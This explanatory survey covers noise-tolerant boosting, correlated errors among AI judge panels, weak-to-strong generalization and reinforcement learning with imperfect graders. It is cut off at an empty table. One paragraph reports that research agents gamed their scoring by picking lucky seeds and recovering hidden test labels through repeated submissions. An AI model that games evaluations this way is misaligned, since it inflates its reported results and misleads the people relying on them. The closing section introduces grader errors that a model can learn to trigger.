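| Booster | Examples needed | With γ₀ = 0.1, ε = 0.01 | Running time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kalai and Kanade, 2009 | 1/(γ₀ε)⁴ | 10¹² | polynomial |
| Ghai and Singh, 2024 | 1/(γ₀ε)³ | 10⁹ | polynomial |
| Ghai and Singh, 2025 | 1/(γ₀ε)² labeled, 1/(γ₀ε)³ unlabeled | 10⁶ labeled, 10⁹ unlabeled | polynomial |
| *Revisiting Agnostic Boosting* | 1/(γ₀ε)² | 10⁶ | exponential |
| *Sample-Near-Optimal Agnostic Boosting*, 2026 | 1/(γ₀ε)² | 10⁶ | polynomial if the other parameters are fixed |

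The two most recent algorithms also work with any weak learner whose γ₀ is above ε₀, while the earlier ones in the table require ε₀ to shrink along with the target ε. The 2026 algorithm is the first to combine nearly optimal data use with a polynomial running time, but the polynomial has a very high degree. With n examples and a weak learner that needs m₀ of them, the algorithm may make on the order of n^(m₀ + 3) calls, or n^103 if m₀ is 100. For now, running an agnostic booster in practice requires a method that uses more data.

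When labelers err only occasionally, so that err* is no larger than about ε, the number of examples needed grows as 1/ε, as it does with clean labels, rather than as 1/ε². For an ε of 1%, this reduces the number needed by a factor of about 100.

### A booster that makes no assumption about the noise

Mazuelas and Álvarez take a different approach to arbitrary wrong labels. Their method, RMBoost, looks for the weighted vote that maximizes the average margin minus a penalty for large votes, while keeping the total vote on every possible email between −½ and ½. It does not call a noise-tolerant weak learner on reweighted data. The final classifier flags an email with probability ½ plus the email's total vote or, in the usual deterministic version, whenever the total vote is positive.

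The limits on the total vote restrict the influence of any one label. If one of 1,000 labels flips, the average margin of any permitted vote changes by at most 0.001, and ten wrong labels change it by at most 0.01. A convex potential does not limit a label's influence in this way. Mazuelas and Álvarez bound how much worse RMBoost does than an ideal version trained on unlimited clean data. The part of the bound due to wrong labels is twice the fraction of labels that are wrong, multiplied by the total difference between the weights in the two votes.

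RMBoost's guarantee limits the damage but doesn't promise high accuracy. If the rules have an edge of 0.1, some vote puts 60% of its weight on the right label for every email. Under RMBoost's limits, that vote's margin may be no more than 0.1, and the randomized classifier then has an error of 40%. Ordinary boosting would count the same vote as perfect. The deterministic classifier's error bound is twice that of the randomized one, although the deterministic classifier often does better in practice. RMBoost's guarantee is therefore most useful when the rules already agree strongly on most emails and the pattern of errors is unknown.

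### Why a method for harder noise can fail on easier noise

Random noise is a special case of Massart noise, which is easier than agnostic noise. But Diakonikolas and colleagues explain that an agnostic booster does not cover all three, because each booster relies on a weak learner for the same kind of noise.

A filter that flags an email when several numerical features all lie within certain ranges is, geometrically, a box. Weak learning of a single box is computationally hard under agnostic noise, so an agnostic booster has no efficient weak learner to use. Massart noise is easier, and Diakonikolas and colleagues give a weak learner under it for combinations of a fixed number of boxes. Only a booster designed for Massart noise can use this weak learner, and theirs turns it into a filter with an error close to η.

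If a Massart weak learner is used with an agnostic booster, reweighting can make wrong labels more likely than right ones on some emails, as with the 100 newsletters. This violates the learner's assumptions, so its guarantee no longer applies. The same data may still be acceptable for an agnostic weak learner, whose guarantee depends on the total share of wrong labels and not on which emails have them.

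Boosters for random noise can also fail under Massart noise, where the flip rate can vary between emails. Sorting emails by the rules' predictions does no harm, but Kalai and Servedio's formula for balancing a leaf assumes one flip rate for all its emails. If the rate varies, balancing can leave some emails with mostly wrong labels. SmoothBoost needs a weak learner that tolerates bad examples in any position, so one that only tolerates uniform random flips isn't enough.

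The choice of booster therefore depends on both the labeler's errors and the weak learner. The table's guarantees for a 1% rate use the examples above. The table gives error against the labels for Massart and agnostic noise, against the correct labels for random noise, and against the training sample's labels for SmoothBoost.

| Kind of error | Method | Guaranteed error | With η = 1% | Main price | Proven limit |
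|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious | SmoothBoost | below η divided by the weak learner's tolerance | 10% at a tolerance of 10% | Rounds grow as 1/κ; data is about 1/γ² times the weak learner's sample | η/(1 − η) for any algorithm |
| Random | Branching programs, martingale boosting | η + τ for any τ above zero | just above 1% | Number of rules grows as 1/γ⁴ | η for efficient black-box boosters, unless the weak learner meets a stronger condition |
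| Massart | Withholding examples on which the rules agree | slightly above η | about 1.4% | Data grows as 1/(ηγ²) times the weak learner's sample | about η for efficient black-box boosters, even if very few labels are wrong |
| Agnostic | Agnostic boosters | err* + ε | 1% + ε if a perfect rule is in the class | An agnostic weak learner, which may not exist | About 1/(γ₀ε)² examples in the worst case |

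## Combining several weak labelers and training a stronger model on their labels

The boosters described so far work with whatever labels they receive. A designer with several labelers can also improve the labels before training, most simply by having the labelers vote on each email.

If three labelers each err independently on a share η of the emails, their majority vote is wrong only when at least two of them err on the same email, which happens with probability 3η² − 2η³, or about 0.03% when η is 1%. Among a thousand emails, the expected number of wrong labels falls from ten to 0.3, and the vote has a 74% chance of getting every email right. The same formula gave the error of the three rules in Schapire's first booster. Schapire did not need independence because he chose the training data for the second and third rules to counter the mistakes of the earlier ones, which a designer cannot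 do with a group of people.

A million emails would still have about 300 wrong labels after a majority vote of three labelers. If boosting concentrates on these labels as fast as it did in the earlier spam example, a perfect filter's edge falls below 0.1 after 33 rounds instead of 17. With seven independent labelers per email, the expected number of wrong labels drops to 0.34.

These figures assume that the labelers err independently. If all three make the same mistakes, for example on a newsletter they all forgot they had subscribed to, the vote is wrong as often as any one of them.

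### Correlation and effective votes

In most groups of labelers, the errors are somewhere between independent and identical. The correlation φ between two labelers' errors is 0 if the errors are independent and 1 if they are identical. If two labelers each err on 1% of emails and φ is 0.39, then when one is wrong, the other is also wrong about 40% of the time.

A formula from survey statistics, due to Leslie Kish, converts the average correlation among k labelers into an effective number of independent votes:

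effective votes = k / (1 + (k − 1)φ).

The average of k correlated votes fluctuates as much as the average of a smaller, effective number of independent votes. As k grows, this effective number approaches 1/φ, so adding labelers cannot raise it above that limit.

The table applies the formula to labelers who each err 1% of the time. The last column is for labelers who all give the same answer, right or wrong, on a random share φ of the emails and err independently on the rest.

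| Correlation φ | Effective votes of 3 | Effective votes of 9 | Limit for any number | Error of a vote of 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 9 | none | 0.03% |
| 0.1 | 2.5 | 5 | 10 | 0.13% |
| 0.39 | 1.7 | 2.2 | 2.6 | 0.41% |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1% |

When errors are rare, even a weak correlation between them greatly raises the labelers' joint error. At φ = 0.1, three labelers still have 2.5 effective votes, but their joint error is four times as high as with independent errors. Using nine labelers instead of three lowers the joint error only from 0.13% to 0.10%.

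Voting also changes the mix of errors. At φ = 0.1, about a tenth of one labeler's errors come from the shared answers, but these account for 79% of the errors that remain after a vote of three. The vote removes most of the errors that resemble random noise and leaves the shared misconceptions, for which boosting has the weakest guarantees.

### How many votes a panel of AI models is worth

Developers often replace human labelers with a panel of language models, usually called AI judges, hoping that models from different companies make different mistakes. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) tested nine models from seven companies, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. In the main test, each model read 1,000 pairs of sentences and decided whether the second followed from the first, contradicted it, or did neither. A hundred people had labeled each pair, and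 Kohli counted their most common answer as correct.

The nine models erred on 28% to 36% of the pairs, and the average correlation between their errors was 0.39. By Kish's formula, their votes were equivalent to 2.18 independent votes. The majority vote was right on 72.0% of the pairs, compared with 71.8% for the best single model and about 94% for simulated voters with the same error rates but independent errors. All nine models were wrong on 51 pairs, so no method of counting their votes could have found the right answer there. Unanimous answers were wrong 9.1% of the time, whereas independent voters would almost never have all agreed on a wrong answer.

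Some of these errors may reflect sentence pairs that have no clear answer, since Kohli included many on which people disagreed. But on the 179 pairs where at least 80% of the people agreed, the nine votes were worth only 2.67 independent votes. Two other sets of sentence problems and a test of choosing the better of two responses gave figures between 2.0 and 2.5. Asking the models to reason before answering made their errors more correlated. Using models from different companies helped little, and the most correlated pair was Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. People were more independent than the models, and Kohli estimates that ten human answers per item were worth between four and six independent votes.

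Two more sophisticated ways of combining the labelers' votes recovered little of the lost accuracy. The Dawid–Skene method estimates each labeler's error rates from the pattern of agreement among labelers, without knowing the right answers. This pattern is misleading when labelers share mistakes, and in the main test the method lowered accuracy to 70.7%. Weighting each labeler's vote by its measured accuracy gave 72.2%. Across four data sets, neither method closed more than 11% of the accuracy gap between these labelers and independent ones.

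Other panels have similar limits. *RoPoLL* (2026) reports average correlations of 0.49 to 0.71 among 13 AI judges, which limits a panel of any size to between 1.4 and 2.0 effective votes. The highest correlation was on a data set whose reference labels came from GPT-4. The 21 judge configurations in *SynthAVE* (2026), which labels product data for online shops, were together worth about 2.6 effective votes. The correlation between configurations' errors was 0.53 within a model family and 0.34 across families, so adding a new model helped more than adding a new prompt.

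The *SynthAVE* panel was nevertheless more accurate than any of its members. A panel with few effective votes can still be useful, especially if nobody knows which member is best. In one of Kohli's tests, the best model was right on 84.2% of the items, but the panel was right on only 77.7% because weaker models outvoted the best one. However, identifying the best model required correct answers to test against. The same limit on effective votes applies when copies of one AI agent vote on each step of a long computation.

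### Buying extra labels only where they matter

When labelers vote on every email, the number of labelers per email must grow with ln(m) for a designer to be confident that the vote is right on all m emails, even if errors are independent. Awasthi, Blum and colleagues (2017) reduce the average number per email to a constant in *Efficient PAC Learning from the Crowd* by combining labeling with boosting.

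One approach assumes a large pool of email labelers in which, say, 70% are perfect and the other 30% may answer in any way. It also assumes that some rule in a known class classifies every email correctly, and that an efficient algorithm can find such a rule from correctly labeled examples. If each email were labeled once, by a random labeler, the probability of a wrong label would vary between emails but never exceed 30%. This is Massart noise, for which efficient learning algorithms exist only in special cases. Asking several labelers about the same email avoids this problem.

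The method is a version of Schapire's three-rule booster. For a target error of κ, it works as follows.

1. Take a small random sample of emails, ask many labelers about each one, and train a first filter on the majority answers. Its error should be at most ½√κ.
2. Run a cheap test on a much larger sample to find emails that the first filter probably got wrong. Ask many labelers about these and about another small random sample. Train a second filter on a mix of emails in which the first filter is wrong half the time.
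3. Ask many labelers about a small sample of emails on which the two filters disagree, and train a third filter on the majority answers. The final classifier is the majority vote of the three filters.

If κ is 1%, each filter can have a 5% error on its own data, and the vote's error is then at most 0.73%. Training a filter to 5% error takes far fewer examples than training one to 1%, so the samples that need many labels per email stay small.

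The test in step 2 asks random labelers about an email one at a time and drops the email as soon as a majority of the answers so far agrees with the first filter. If this has not happened after a fixed number of answers, which grows with ln(1/κ), the test keeps the email. When the filter is right, the first answer agrees with it at least 70% of the time. If the first answer disagrees, the agreeing answers must make up a deficit of one and then gain a lead of one, which takes twice as many answers on average as gaining a lead of one from the start. In the worst case, the average number of answers N therefore satisfies N = 1 + 0.3 × 2N, so N = 2.5.

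When the filter is wrong, the test keeps the email with probability at least 4/7. Suppose the first filter misclassifies 500 of 10,000 emails. On average, the test keeps at least 286 of those 500 and fewer than 950 of the other 9,500. The method then needs many labels for only about 1,200 emails instead of 10,000. Missing some of the filter's mistakes does little harm, because every mistake has the same minimum chance of being kept, and a somewhat larger sample makes up for the loss.

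For small enough κ, the total number of labels is a constant multiple of the number of examples needed to learn from a perfect labeler. Each person in the pool has to answer only one question.

The proof for the 70% case requires only that a random labeler be right with probability at least 0.7 on every email. No labeler has to be perfect, as long as at most 30% of the pool is wrong on any given email. But if most labelers are wrong on the same emails, the method fails, because it treats the majority answers as correct and never checks them.

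If fewer than half of the labelers are perfect, a few answers from a trusted expert can restore the guarantee. Suppose 40% of the pool is perfect and the answers on some email split evenly. The expert's answer reveals which half is wrong, and dropping that half leaves a pool in which 80% are perfect. In general, if a share α of the labelers is perfect, at most 2/α expert answers are enough, and the number of labels per example grows as 1/α.

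If no labeler is perfect, the problem can be as hard as learning under agnostic noise, for example when all labelers follow the same slightly wrong rule. Even without perfect labelers, Awasthi and colleagues can separate good labelers from bad ones if at least half of the pool is good and each bad labeler's error rate is at least four times the maximum allowed for a good one. If that maximum is 1%, each labeler has to answer at least several hundred questions.

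### Training a strong model on a weaker model's labels

Ordinary boosting assumes a weak learner and correct labels, but AI developers increasingly have capable models learning from less capable labelers. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Burns, Izmailov and colleagues, 2023), a study from OpenAI, used a small language model in place of a human supervisor to model a future in which people have to supervise AI systems more capable than they are.

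Their experiment has three steps. They first train the small model, or teacher, on correct labels and let it label new examples. They then train a large model, the student, on the teacher's labels, mistakes included. Finally, they train another copy of the large model on correct labels to find out how well it could have done. The result is the performance gap recovered, or PGR:

PGR = (student's score − teacher's score) / (score with correct labels − teacher's score).

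If the teacher scores 60%, the student scores 75%, and the same student model trained on correct labels scores 90%, then the PGR is 0.5. A student that copies its teacher exactly has a PGR of zero.

Burns and colleagues used models from the GPT-4 family. The student's pretraining used up to ten million times as much compute as the teacher's. Students nearly always outperformed their teachers, but the gains varied widely.

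| Task | PGR with plain training | What helped |
|---|---|---|
| 22 text classification data sets | above 0.2, often above 0.5 for the largest students | Rewarding confidence raised PGR from about 0.25 to nearly 0.8 for the weakest teacher and strongest student |
| Chess puzzles | near 0 for the weakest teachers, above 0.4 for small gaps | Training a chain of models of increasing size, each on the previous one's labels |
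| Predicting which chatbot response people prefer | about 0.1, rarely above 0.2 | Training first on the text of the responses, without labels, added 0.1 to 0.2 |

The confidence method adds a term to the training objective that reinforces the student's own predictions, even where they contradict the teacher's label. AdaBoost does nearly the opposite: it gives more weight to an example when the current rule disagrees with the label. This weighting makes sense if the labels are right and the rule is weak, but here the rule is usually more reliable than the label.

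### When the student corrects the teacher

A student can outperform its teacher only by disagreeing with some of the teacher's labels. For predictions measured by squared error, there is a geometric explanation of how this can help. Suppose the functions that the student can represent form a convex set that contains the truth. Training on unlimited data from the teacher then finds the point in this set closest to the teacher's function. The lines from that point to the teacher and to the truth meet at a right angle or wider, so by Pythagoras's theorem

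student's error ≤ teacher's error − misfit,

where the misfit is the average squared difference between the student's predictions and the teacher's. If the teacher's error is 0.10 and the misfit is 0.04, the student's error is at most 0.06. For students trained in practice, *Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Bregman Bias-Variance Decomposition* (2025) describes a version with an extra residual term, which can cancel the gain if it is as large as the misfit.

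The student therefore copies the errors it can easily represent and corrects the rest. *What Makes a Strong Model?* (2026) separates these two kinds of error in linear regression. The student can filter out the random scatter in the teacher's predictions, but any part of the true pattern that the teacher cannot represent limits how well the student can perform. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) similarly concludes that, for graders used as rewards, the structure of errors matters more than their rate.

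The gain can be large in favorable cases. *Quadratic Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Random Feature Networks via Random Matrix Theory* (Oliveira and Paquette, 2026) analyzes simple two-layer networks in which the student's error can shrink as the square of the teacher's. The improvement is smaller or disappears with other targets or training times.

The student's advantage can come from several sources. Awano and Suzuki (2026), in *The Mechanism of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, prove for another kind of two-layer network that a weak teacher can bring out knowledge the student already has from earlier training. But the student doesn't need superior ability. *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) considers a student that has the same capacity and training rule as its teacher and learns from a limited number of the teacher's labels. The limited data prevent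 the student from reproducing the teacher exactly, and this alone can make it more accurate than the teacher.

More training on the same labels can undo the correction. Oh, Song and Yun (2025) analyzed a simple image-type network with plentiful data in *From Linear to Nonlinear* and found that the student corrects wrong labels early in training but can get worse later. Burns and colleagues saw the same pattern in language models, where the decline sometimes began before the student had gone through the data once. On the text tasks, stopping at the best moment would have raised PGR by 0.15, but finding that moment required correct labels. On the mislabeled beans, XGBoost also corrected wrong labels early in training and got worse later.

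Larger students copied fewer of their teacher's errors in these experiments. Burns and colleagues warn that this may not carry over to human supervisors. Language models are trained extensively to predict human text but very little to predict the output of smaller models, so they may copy human errors more easily. Their initial training data also contained human discussions of many of the test tasks, which may have made their knowledge unusually easy to bring out.

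How much a student improves on its teacher also depends on the mix of examples. Photographs usually show cows on pasture and camels in desert, so a weak teacher may partly rely on the background to tell them apart. *Does Weak-to-strong Generalization Happen under Spurious Correlations?* (Liu, Dong and Lei, 2025) compares the share of untypical pictures, such as a cow in a desert, in the teacher's own training data with their share in the pictures it labels for the student. In the paper's regression model, a student with enough labels always outperforms the teacher if the two shares are equal. If they differ, the gain tends to shrink with the square of the difference, and the student may not outperform the teacher even with unlimited labels. Experiments on image data sets supported the theory. Retraining the student only on the examples it was most confident about improved the results and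 did not require identifying the untypical pictures.

### Results from 2025 and 2026

Many recent methods also use the student to decide which of the teacher's labels to trust. *SwS* (2025) trained a mathematical reasoning model on answers from a generally weaker teacher, leaving out problems on which the two consistently disagreed, and the student still improved. Like BrownBoost, such a filter may discard correct labels on the hard problems from which the student has most to learn.

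The largest reported gains came from AI agents. *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (Wen, Qiu and colleagues, April 2026) describes an experiment at Anthropic in which nine agents running on Claude Opus 4.6 looked for better training methods. The teacher had half a billion parameters and the student four billion, and the task was predicting which chatbot response people preferred. Two researchers had spent seven days tuning four existing methods and reached a PGR of 0.23. The agents reached 0.97 within five days, at a cost of about $18,000.

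The agents used the student's knowledge in several ways. One method, with a PGR of 0.93, looked for a direction in the student's internal representations that separates true from false answers, and gave less weight to labels that contradicted it. Another, with a PGR of 0.78, estimated how the teacher's error rate varied with an example's features and combined this estimate with the student's judgment to correct the labels. A third, with a PGR of 0.75, kept only the half of the examples whose labels best fit the student's representations, for instance because similar examples had the same label.

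The figure of 0.97 probably overstates what such methods would achieve on new data, because the agents could submit predictions for scoring as often as they liked. Some selected lucky random seeds, and some recovered hidden test labels by changing one answer at a time and seeing how the score changed. The best method also worked on mathematics and coding tasks that the agents had not used in their search, while a second worked only on mathematics. When Wen and colleagues tried one of the leading methods on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production training system, accuracy improved by only half a point, which was within the noise.

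### Boosting the teachers

Another approach is to improve the labels by boosting the weak teachers before training the student. *Improving Weak-to-Strong Generalization with Scalable Oversight and Ensemble Learning* (2024) applied AdaBoost and gradient boosting to weak teachers on classification tasks. Agrawal, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *EnsemW2S*, describe its gains as limited and extend the idea to language models that generate text.

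EnsemW2S treats each token of a correct answer, meaning each word or piece of a word, as a separate example, and all tokens start with equal weight. Each round draws tokens according to their weights and trains a new copy of the weak model on them. The method then measures the model's weighted error ε_t at predicting each token from the correct tokens before it. It compares this with ε_pre, the error of the original model before any of this training, and stops if ε_t is not lower. Otherwise, the new model gets a vote of

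α_t = ln((1 − ε_t)/ε_t) + ln(ε_pre/(1 − ε_pre)).

The method multiplies the weight of every token that the new model got wrong by e^(α_t), then rescales the weights. If ε_pre is 0.6 and ε_t is 0.4, the model's vote α_t is 0.81 and the factor e^(α_t) is 2.25. The tokens that the model got wrong then hold 60% of the weight, so its error on the new weighting equals ε_pre. AdaBoost's update similarly brings the latest rule's error on the new weighting to one half.

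The ensemble answers a new question one token at a time. At each step, it adds up the models' probabilities for the next token, weighted by their votes, and draws a token from the result. For multiple-choice questions, it then selects the option closest to the completed answer. The strong student trains on the ensemble's answers and the correctly labeled examples that the weak models learned from.

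Agrawal and colleagues tested this by combining up to five weak models on multiple-choice questions about science (ARC), cause and effect (Quartz) and mathematics (Math-MC). The table gives accuracy in percent for weak models with three billion parameters and a student with seven billion. In the rows marked "easy to hard", the weak models learned from easy questions and labeled hard ones.

| Data | One weak model | Boosted weak models | Student of one weak model | Student of boosted models | Student with correct labels |
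|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC | 54.0 | 57.0 | 56.7 | 58.7 | 59.4 |
| Quartz | 81.3 | 85.2 | 85.0 | 88.1 | 88.8 |
| Math-MC | 61.7 | 64.0 | 62.9 | 65.0 | 65.9 |
| ARC, easy to hard | 43.0 | 45.8 | 45.4 | 46.7 | 51.2 |
| Quartz, easy to hard | 81.0 | 82.0 | 83.3 | 85.7 | 87.5 |

Boosting the teachers improved the student by 1.3 to 3.2 percentage points in these tests. For hard Math-MC questions, Agrawal and colleagues report a gain of 1.2 points in the text, but the scores in their table differ by 3.9 points. When the questions were not split by difficulty, PGR rose from 0.51 to 0.87 on ARC and from 0.49 to 0.91 on Quartz, using the single weak model's score as the baseline.

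These PGR values are not directly comparable with those of Burns and colleagues, who trained their students only on the teacher's labels. In EnsemW2S, a student trained on the correctly labeled examples alone already scored 56.0% on ARC and 83.5% on Quartz. Adding labels from a single weak model raised these scores by 0.7 and 1.5 points, and adding the boosted models' labels instead raised them by 2.7 and 4.6 points.

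How the models' votes are weighted seems to matter. When the weak models had three billion parameters and the questions were not split by difficulty, five models with equal votes were less accurate than a single model on all three data sets. On Quartz, accuracy fell from 81.3% to 76.0%.

### Which boosting assumptions EnsemW2S meets

The boosting stage uses correct labels, as the classical theory requires, so shifting weight toward mistakes emphasizes questions that are hard for the weak models rather than examples a labeler got wrong. Like AdaBoost, the method also measures each new model's error under the current weights before giving it a vote.

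The EnsemW2S condition for a useful weak model is too lenient to guarantee success. In Mukherjee and Schapire's counterexample, which has two examples and three possible labels, one of the two constant rules always has a weighted error of at most one half. If ε_pre is two thirds, the weak learner meets the condition in every round, yet no combination of the rules labels both examples correctly.

Agrawal and colleagues state a theorem that the training error falls exponentially, but their formulas do not support it. The proof needs the factor Z_t, the sum of the weights before rescaling, to be below 1 in every round. Their formulas give Z_t = (1 − ε_t)/(1 − ε_pre), which is above 1 whenever the new model meets the condition. For example, if ε_t is 0.4 and ε_pre is 0.6, Z_t is 1.5, so the bound grows with every round. The only evidence that the method works is the measured gains, which do not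 depend on this proof.

Other assumptions of the theory also fail. The proof treats tokens as independent, but the tokens of one answer depend on each other. During training, each model sees the correct beginning of an answer, whereas during labeling it continues from the ensemble's own tokens, which may be wrong. In the easy-to-hard tests, the ensemble also labels questions from a different distribution than the ones it learned from.

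Boosting also does not protect the student from the ensemble's remaining labeling errors. On ARC, the ensemble answers about 43% of the test questions incorrectly, and the student trained on its labels is less than two percentage points more accurate.

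## Training a model by reinforcement on an imperfect grader

In reinforcement learning with an automatic grader, a model learns from answers it writes itself rather than from a fixed set of examples labeled by a weaker model. It writes several answers to each problem, the grader marks each one 1 (accepted) or 0 (rejected), and an update makes answers with above-average marks more likely and the others less likely. AI developers call this method reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards and use it to improve models at mathematics and programming. The grader can be a program that compares an answer with an answer key, a set of tests for code, or another language model.

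A grader can err by accepting a wrong answer (a false positive) or rejecting a right one (a false negative). Gupta and Joshi, who surveyed 58 studies of such mistakes, describe two graders for the same set of math problems. A rule-based checker rejected 10.4% of right answers and accepted no wrong ones. A language model rejected 16.2% of right answers and accepted 33.6% of wrong ones.

### How J scales the learning signal

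Many developers train with group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which compares each answer with the model's other answers to the same problem. An answer with mark r gets an advantage of

A = (r − r̄)/σ,

where r̄ is the average mark in the group and σ is the standard deviation. If the grader accepts two of eight answers, r̄ is 0.25 and σ is 0.43, so the accepted answers have an advantage of 1.73 and the rejected ones −0.58. The update raises or lowers the probability of each answer according to its advantage. If all eight answers get the same mark, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that group.

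Suppose the grader's errors depend only on whether an answer is right. Let FN be the share of right answers it rejects and FP the share of wrong answers it accepts. A right answer then earns 1 − FN on average and a wrong one earns FP. The difference is

J = 1 − FN − FP,

which statisticians call Youden's index. It is 1 for a perfect grader and 0 for one that accepts right and wrong answers equally often. The rule-based checker above has a J of 0.90, and the language model has a J of 0.50.

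J is the counterpart of the edge in boosting. If right and wrong answers are equally common, the grader marks an answer correctly with probability ½(1 − FN) + ½(1 − FP) = ½ + J/2. Its edge over a coin toss is therefore J/2, so an edge of 0.1 corresponds to a J of 0.2. Accuracy can be misleading when one kind of answer is rare, as with the filter that always answers "good". If right answers are rare, a grader that rejects everything is accurate, but its J is zero.

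Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, worked out what J implies for training. Under GRPO, the average advantage of right answers exceeds that of wrong ones by J/σ. If p is the share of the model's answers to a problem that are wrong, and the model either gives "the right answer" or "the wrong answer", p changes at the rate

dp/dt = −c (J/σ) p²(1 − p)²,

where c is a positive constant that depends on the learning rate. Everything on the right except J is positive, so the sign of J decides the direction. If J is above zero, the share of wrong answers shrinks toward zero. At zero, accuracy only drifts, and below zero, wrong answers take over. With several different right and wrong answers the equation gains another positive factor, which leaves the direction unchanged.

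According to this theory, random errors slow learning but do not change where it ends. At a given p, the model learns J√(p(1 − p))/σ times as fast as it would with a perfect grader. If the model is right half the time and the grader misjudges 25% of right answers and 25% of wrong ones, this ratio is 0.5, so training takes about twice as many steps. If the grader rejects some right answers, the delay grows as the model improves. Once the model is nearly always right, these false negatives cause most of the variation in marks, and the share of wrong answers falls in proportion to 1/t, compared with 1/t² without them.

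The prediction holds only if the model already gives the right answer occasionally, because an update can make an answer more likely only if the model has produced it. A KL penalty, which developers often add to keep the model close to its original behavior, also limits the prediction. With this penalty, training settles where the reward and the penalty balance, so a lower J means lower accuracy however long training lasts.

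### Tests with random errors

Rad and colleagues tested the prediction by training Qwen2.5-3B, a small language model, on about 10,000 Python programming problems. They ran a full set of tests on each program the model wrote, then flipped the result at random with fixed probabilities. The table gives accuracy on 594 new problems after 1,410 training steps, averaged over five runs. Before training, the model solved about 12.8% of these problems.

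| J | Wrong answers accepted | Right answers rejected | Accuracy after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 0% | 20.8% |
| 0.7 | 20% | 10% | 18.6% |
| 0.3 | 0% | 70% | 16.0% |
| 0.3 | 70% | 0% | 14.6% |
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 13.4% |
| −0.1 | 60% | 50% | 0.16% |

The sign of J predicted each time whether the model improved or got worse. With equal training, a grader with a J of 0.3 produced less than half the gain of a perfect one, but the runs were too short to show whether models trained with noisier graders would have caught up.

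False positives do more harm than false negatives at the same J, because the equation divides J by σ, and false positives make σ larger when most answers are wrong. At the start, about 87% of the model's answers were wrong. A grader that rejects 70% of right answers and accepts no wrong ones rewards only 4% of all answers, so σ is 0.19. A grader that accepts every right answer and 70% of wrong ones rewards 74%, so σ is 0.44. The learning signal is therefore 2.3 times as strong with the first grader. With groups of eight answers, as in the experiment, the difference shrinks to about 25%, because the first grader accepts nothing in most groups.

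For a model that is right 87% of the time, the same calculation implies that false positives do less harm than false negatives. This may be why other experiments disagree. *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues, 2026) cites a study by Mitsuhashi and colleagues in which false negatives did more damage on GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems that many models mostly solve.

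*The Climb Carves Wisdom Deeper Than the Summit* (Lv, Xie and colleagues, 2025) provides the best-known evidence that training tolerates grading errors. It trained Qwen-2.5-7B on 57,000 math problems and, for a random share of them, inverted the marks on all the model's answers. With correct marks, the model's MATH-500 score rose from 5% to a peak of 75.85%. With 40% of problems inverted (J = 0.2), the score reached 72.02%. With 50% inverted (J = 0), training failed.

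Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, found a similar tolerance in programming. They trained Qwen3 8B on MBPP, a set of basic Python problems with three tests each, and used the share of tests passed as the reward. With correct marks, the model's average score late in training was 0.890. Inverting all the marks for up to 20% of the groups, chosen afresh each time, lowered the score by less than one percentage point, and inverting them for 30% lowered it by two. At 40% and above, the score dropped substantially. The estimates are rough, and at 20% the true effect could be anywhere from a loss of 2.9 points to a gain of 1.8.

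### Why the same J can give different results

Plesner and colleagues also varied which marks they flipped together. The noise rate in the next table is always 10%, so J is 0.8. The scores are the best each model reached.

| Marks flipped together | Qwen3 8B | GLM4 9B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.900 | 0.905 |
| All marks for a problem | 0.891 | 0.900 |
| One test, for all answers to a problem | 0.893 | 0.891 |
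| All tests for a single answer | 0.864 | 0.866 |
| Each test result separately | 0.854 | 0.875 |

Flipping marks independently lowered performance by 3.0 to 4.6 points, while flipping all the marks in a group together lowered it only a little. Most rows rest on only one or two runs, but the pattern has a simple explanation. Inverting all the marks in a group reverses every advantage, so the average update still points the right way as long as fewer than half the groups are inverted. If all eight answers in a group are right, inverting every mark leaves the marks equal, and the model learns nothing false from them. Flipping single marks in such a group creates differences where none exist. With a 10% chance of a flip per answer, the grader rejects at least one answer in 57% of groups with eight right answers. If it rejects exactly one, that answer's advantage is −2.65, which pushes the model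 strongly away from a right answer.

These false pushes cancel out over enough training, but they make progress less steady, and more groups consist entirely of right answers as the model improves. Lv and colleagues had instead expected that flipping single marks would only slow training and hardly affect the final result, so they inverted the marks for whole problems.

Other models did much worse than J predicts. Gupta and Joshi report that in Lv and colleagues' experiments, Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when 30% of problems had inverted marks, although a J of 0.4 should only have slowed its learning. El Mansouri and colleagues trained several models with independent flips, a KL penalty and a fixed number of passes through the data, and accuracy fell by 0.2 to 30.7 points. Part of the loss may come from a missing safeguard against large updates, since restoring it in a short test recovered about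 six points. Cai and colleagues found that noise could also damage abilities outside the task. A Llama model's score on science questions fell from 73.9% to 43.9% after training on noisy math rewards.

Some results are better than J predicts, which makes them hard to interpret. Lv and colleagues rewarded a model for using typical phrases of careful reasoning, without checking its answers. Its MATH-500 score still peaked at 70.21%, before its reasoning grew so long that it often ran out of space. Much of the gain in this setting therefore comes from drawing out what the model had already learned, and a noisy grader may be enough for that.

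In another experiment that Gupta and Joshi describe, purely random rewards improved a related model, Qwen2.5-Math-7B, by 21.4 points on the same test, compared with 29.1 points for correct rewards. Llama models gained little or got worse. Researchers disagree about the cause, but one possible explanation is that the test problems were in the Qwen model's training data. Given the first 60% of each problem, it could complete 54.6% of them word for word, compared with 3.8% for a Llama model. Of the 46 studies in the survey that trained a model, 44 used one from the Qwen family, so published figures for how much noise training tolerates may not apply to other models.

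### Errors that a model can learn to trigger

Random grading errors do not depend on what an answer contains, so a model cannot learn to trigger them. A systematic error depends on some feature of the problem or the answer, such as its format or a particular word. Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) compared the two in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, using sums of three to six decimal numbers, where a program can check every answer exactly. They added one kind of error at a time to the program's grades and trained Qwen3-1.7B and OLMo3-7B for 500 steps. The table gives each model's accuracy on new sums.

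| Error added to the grader | Qwen3-1.7B | OLMo3-7B | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
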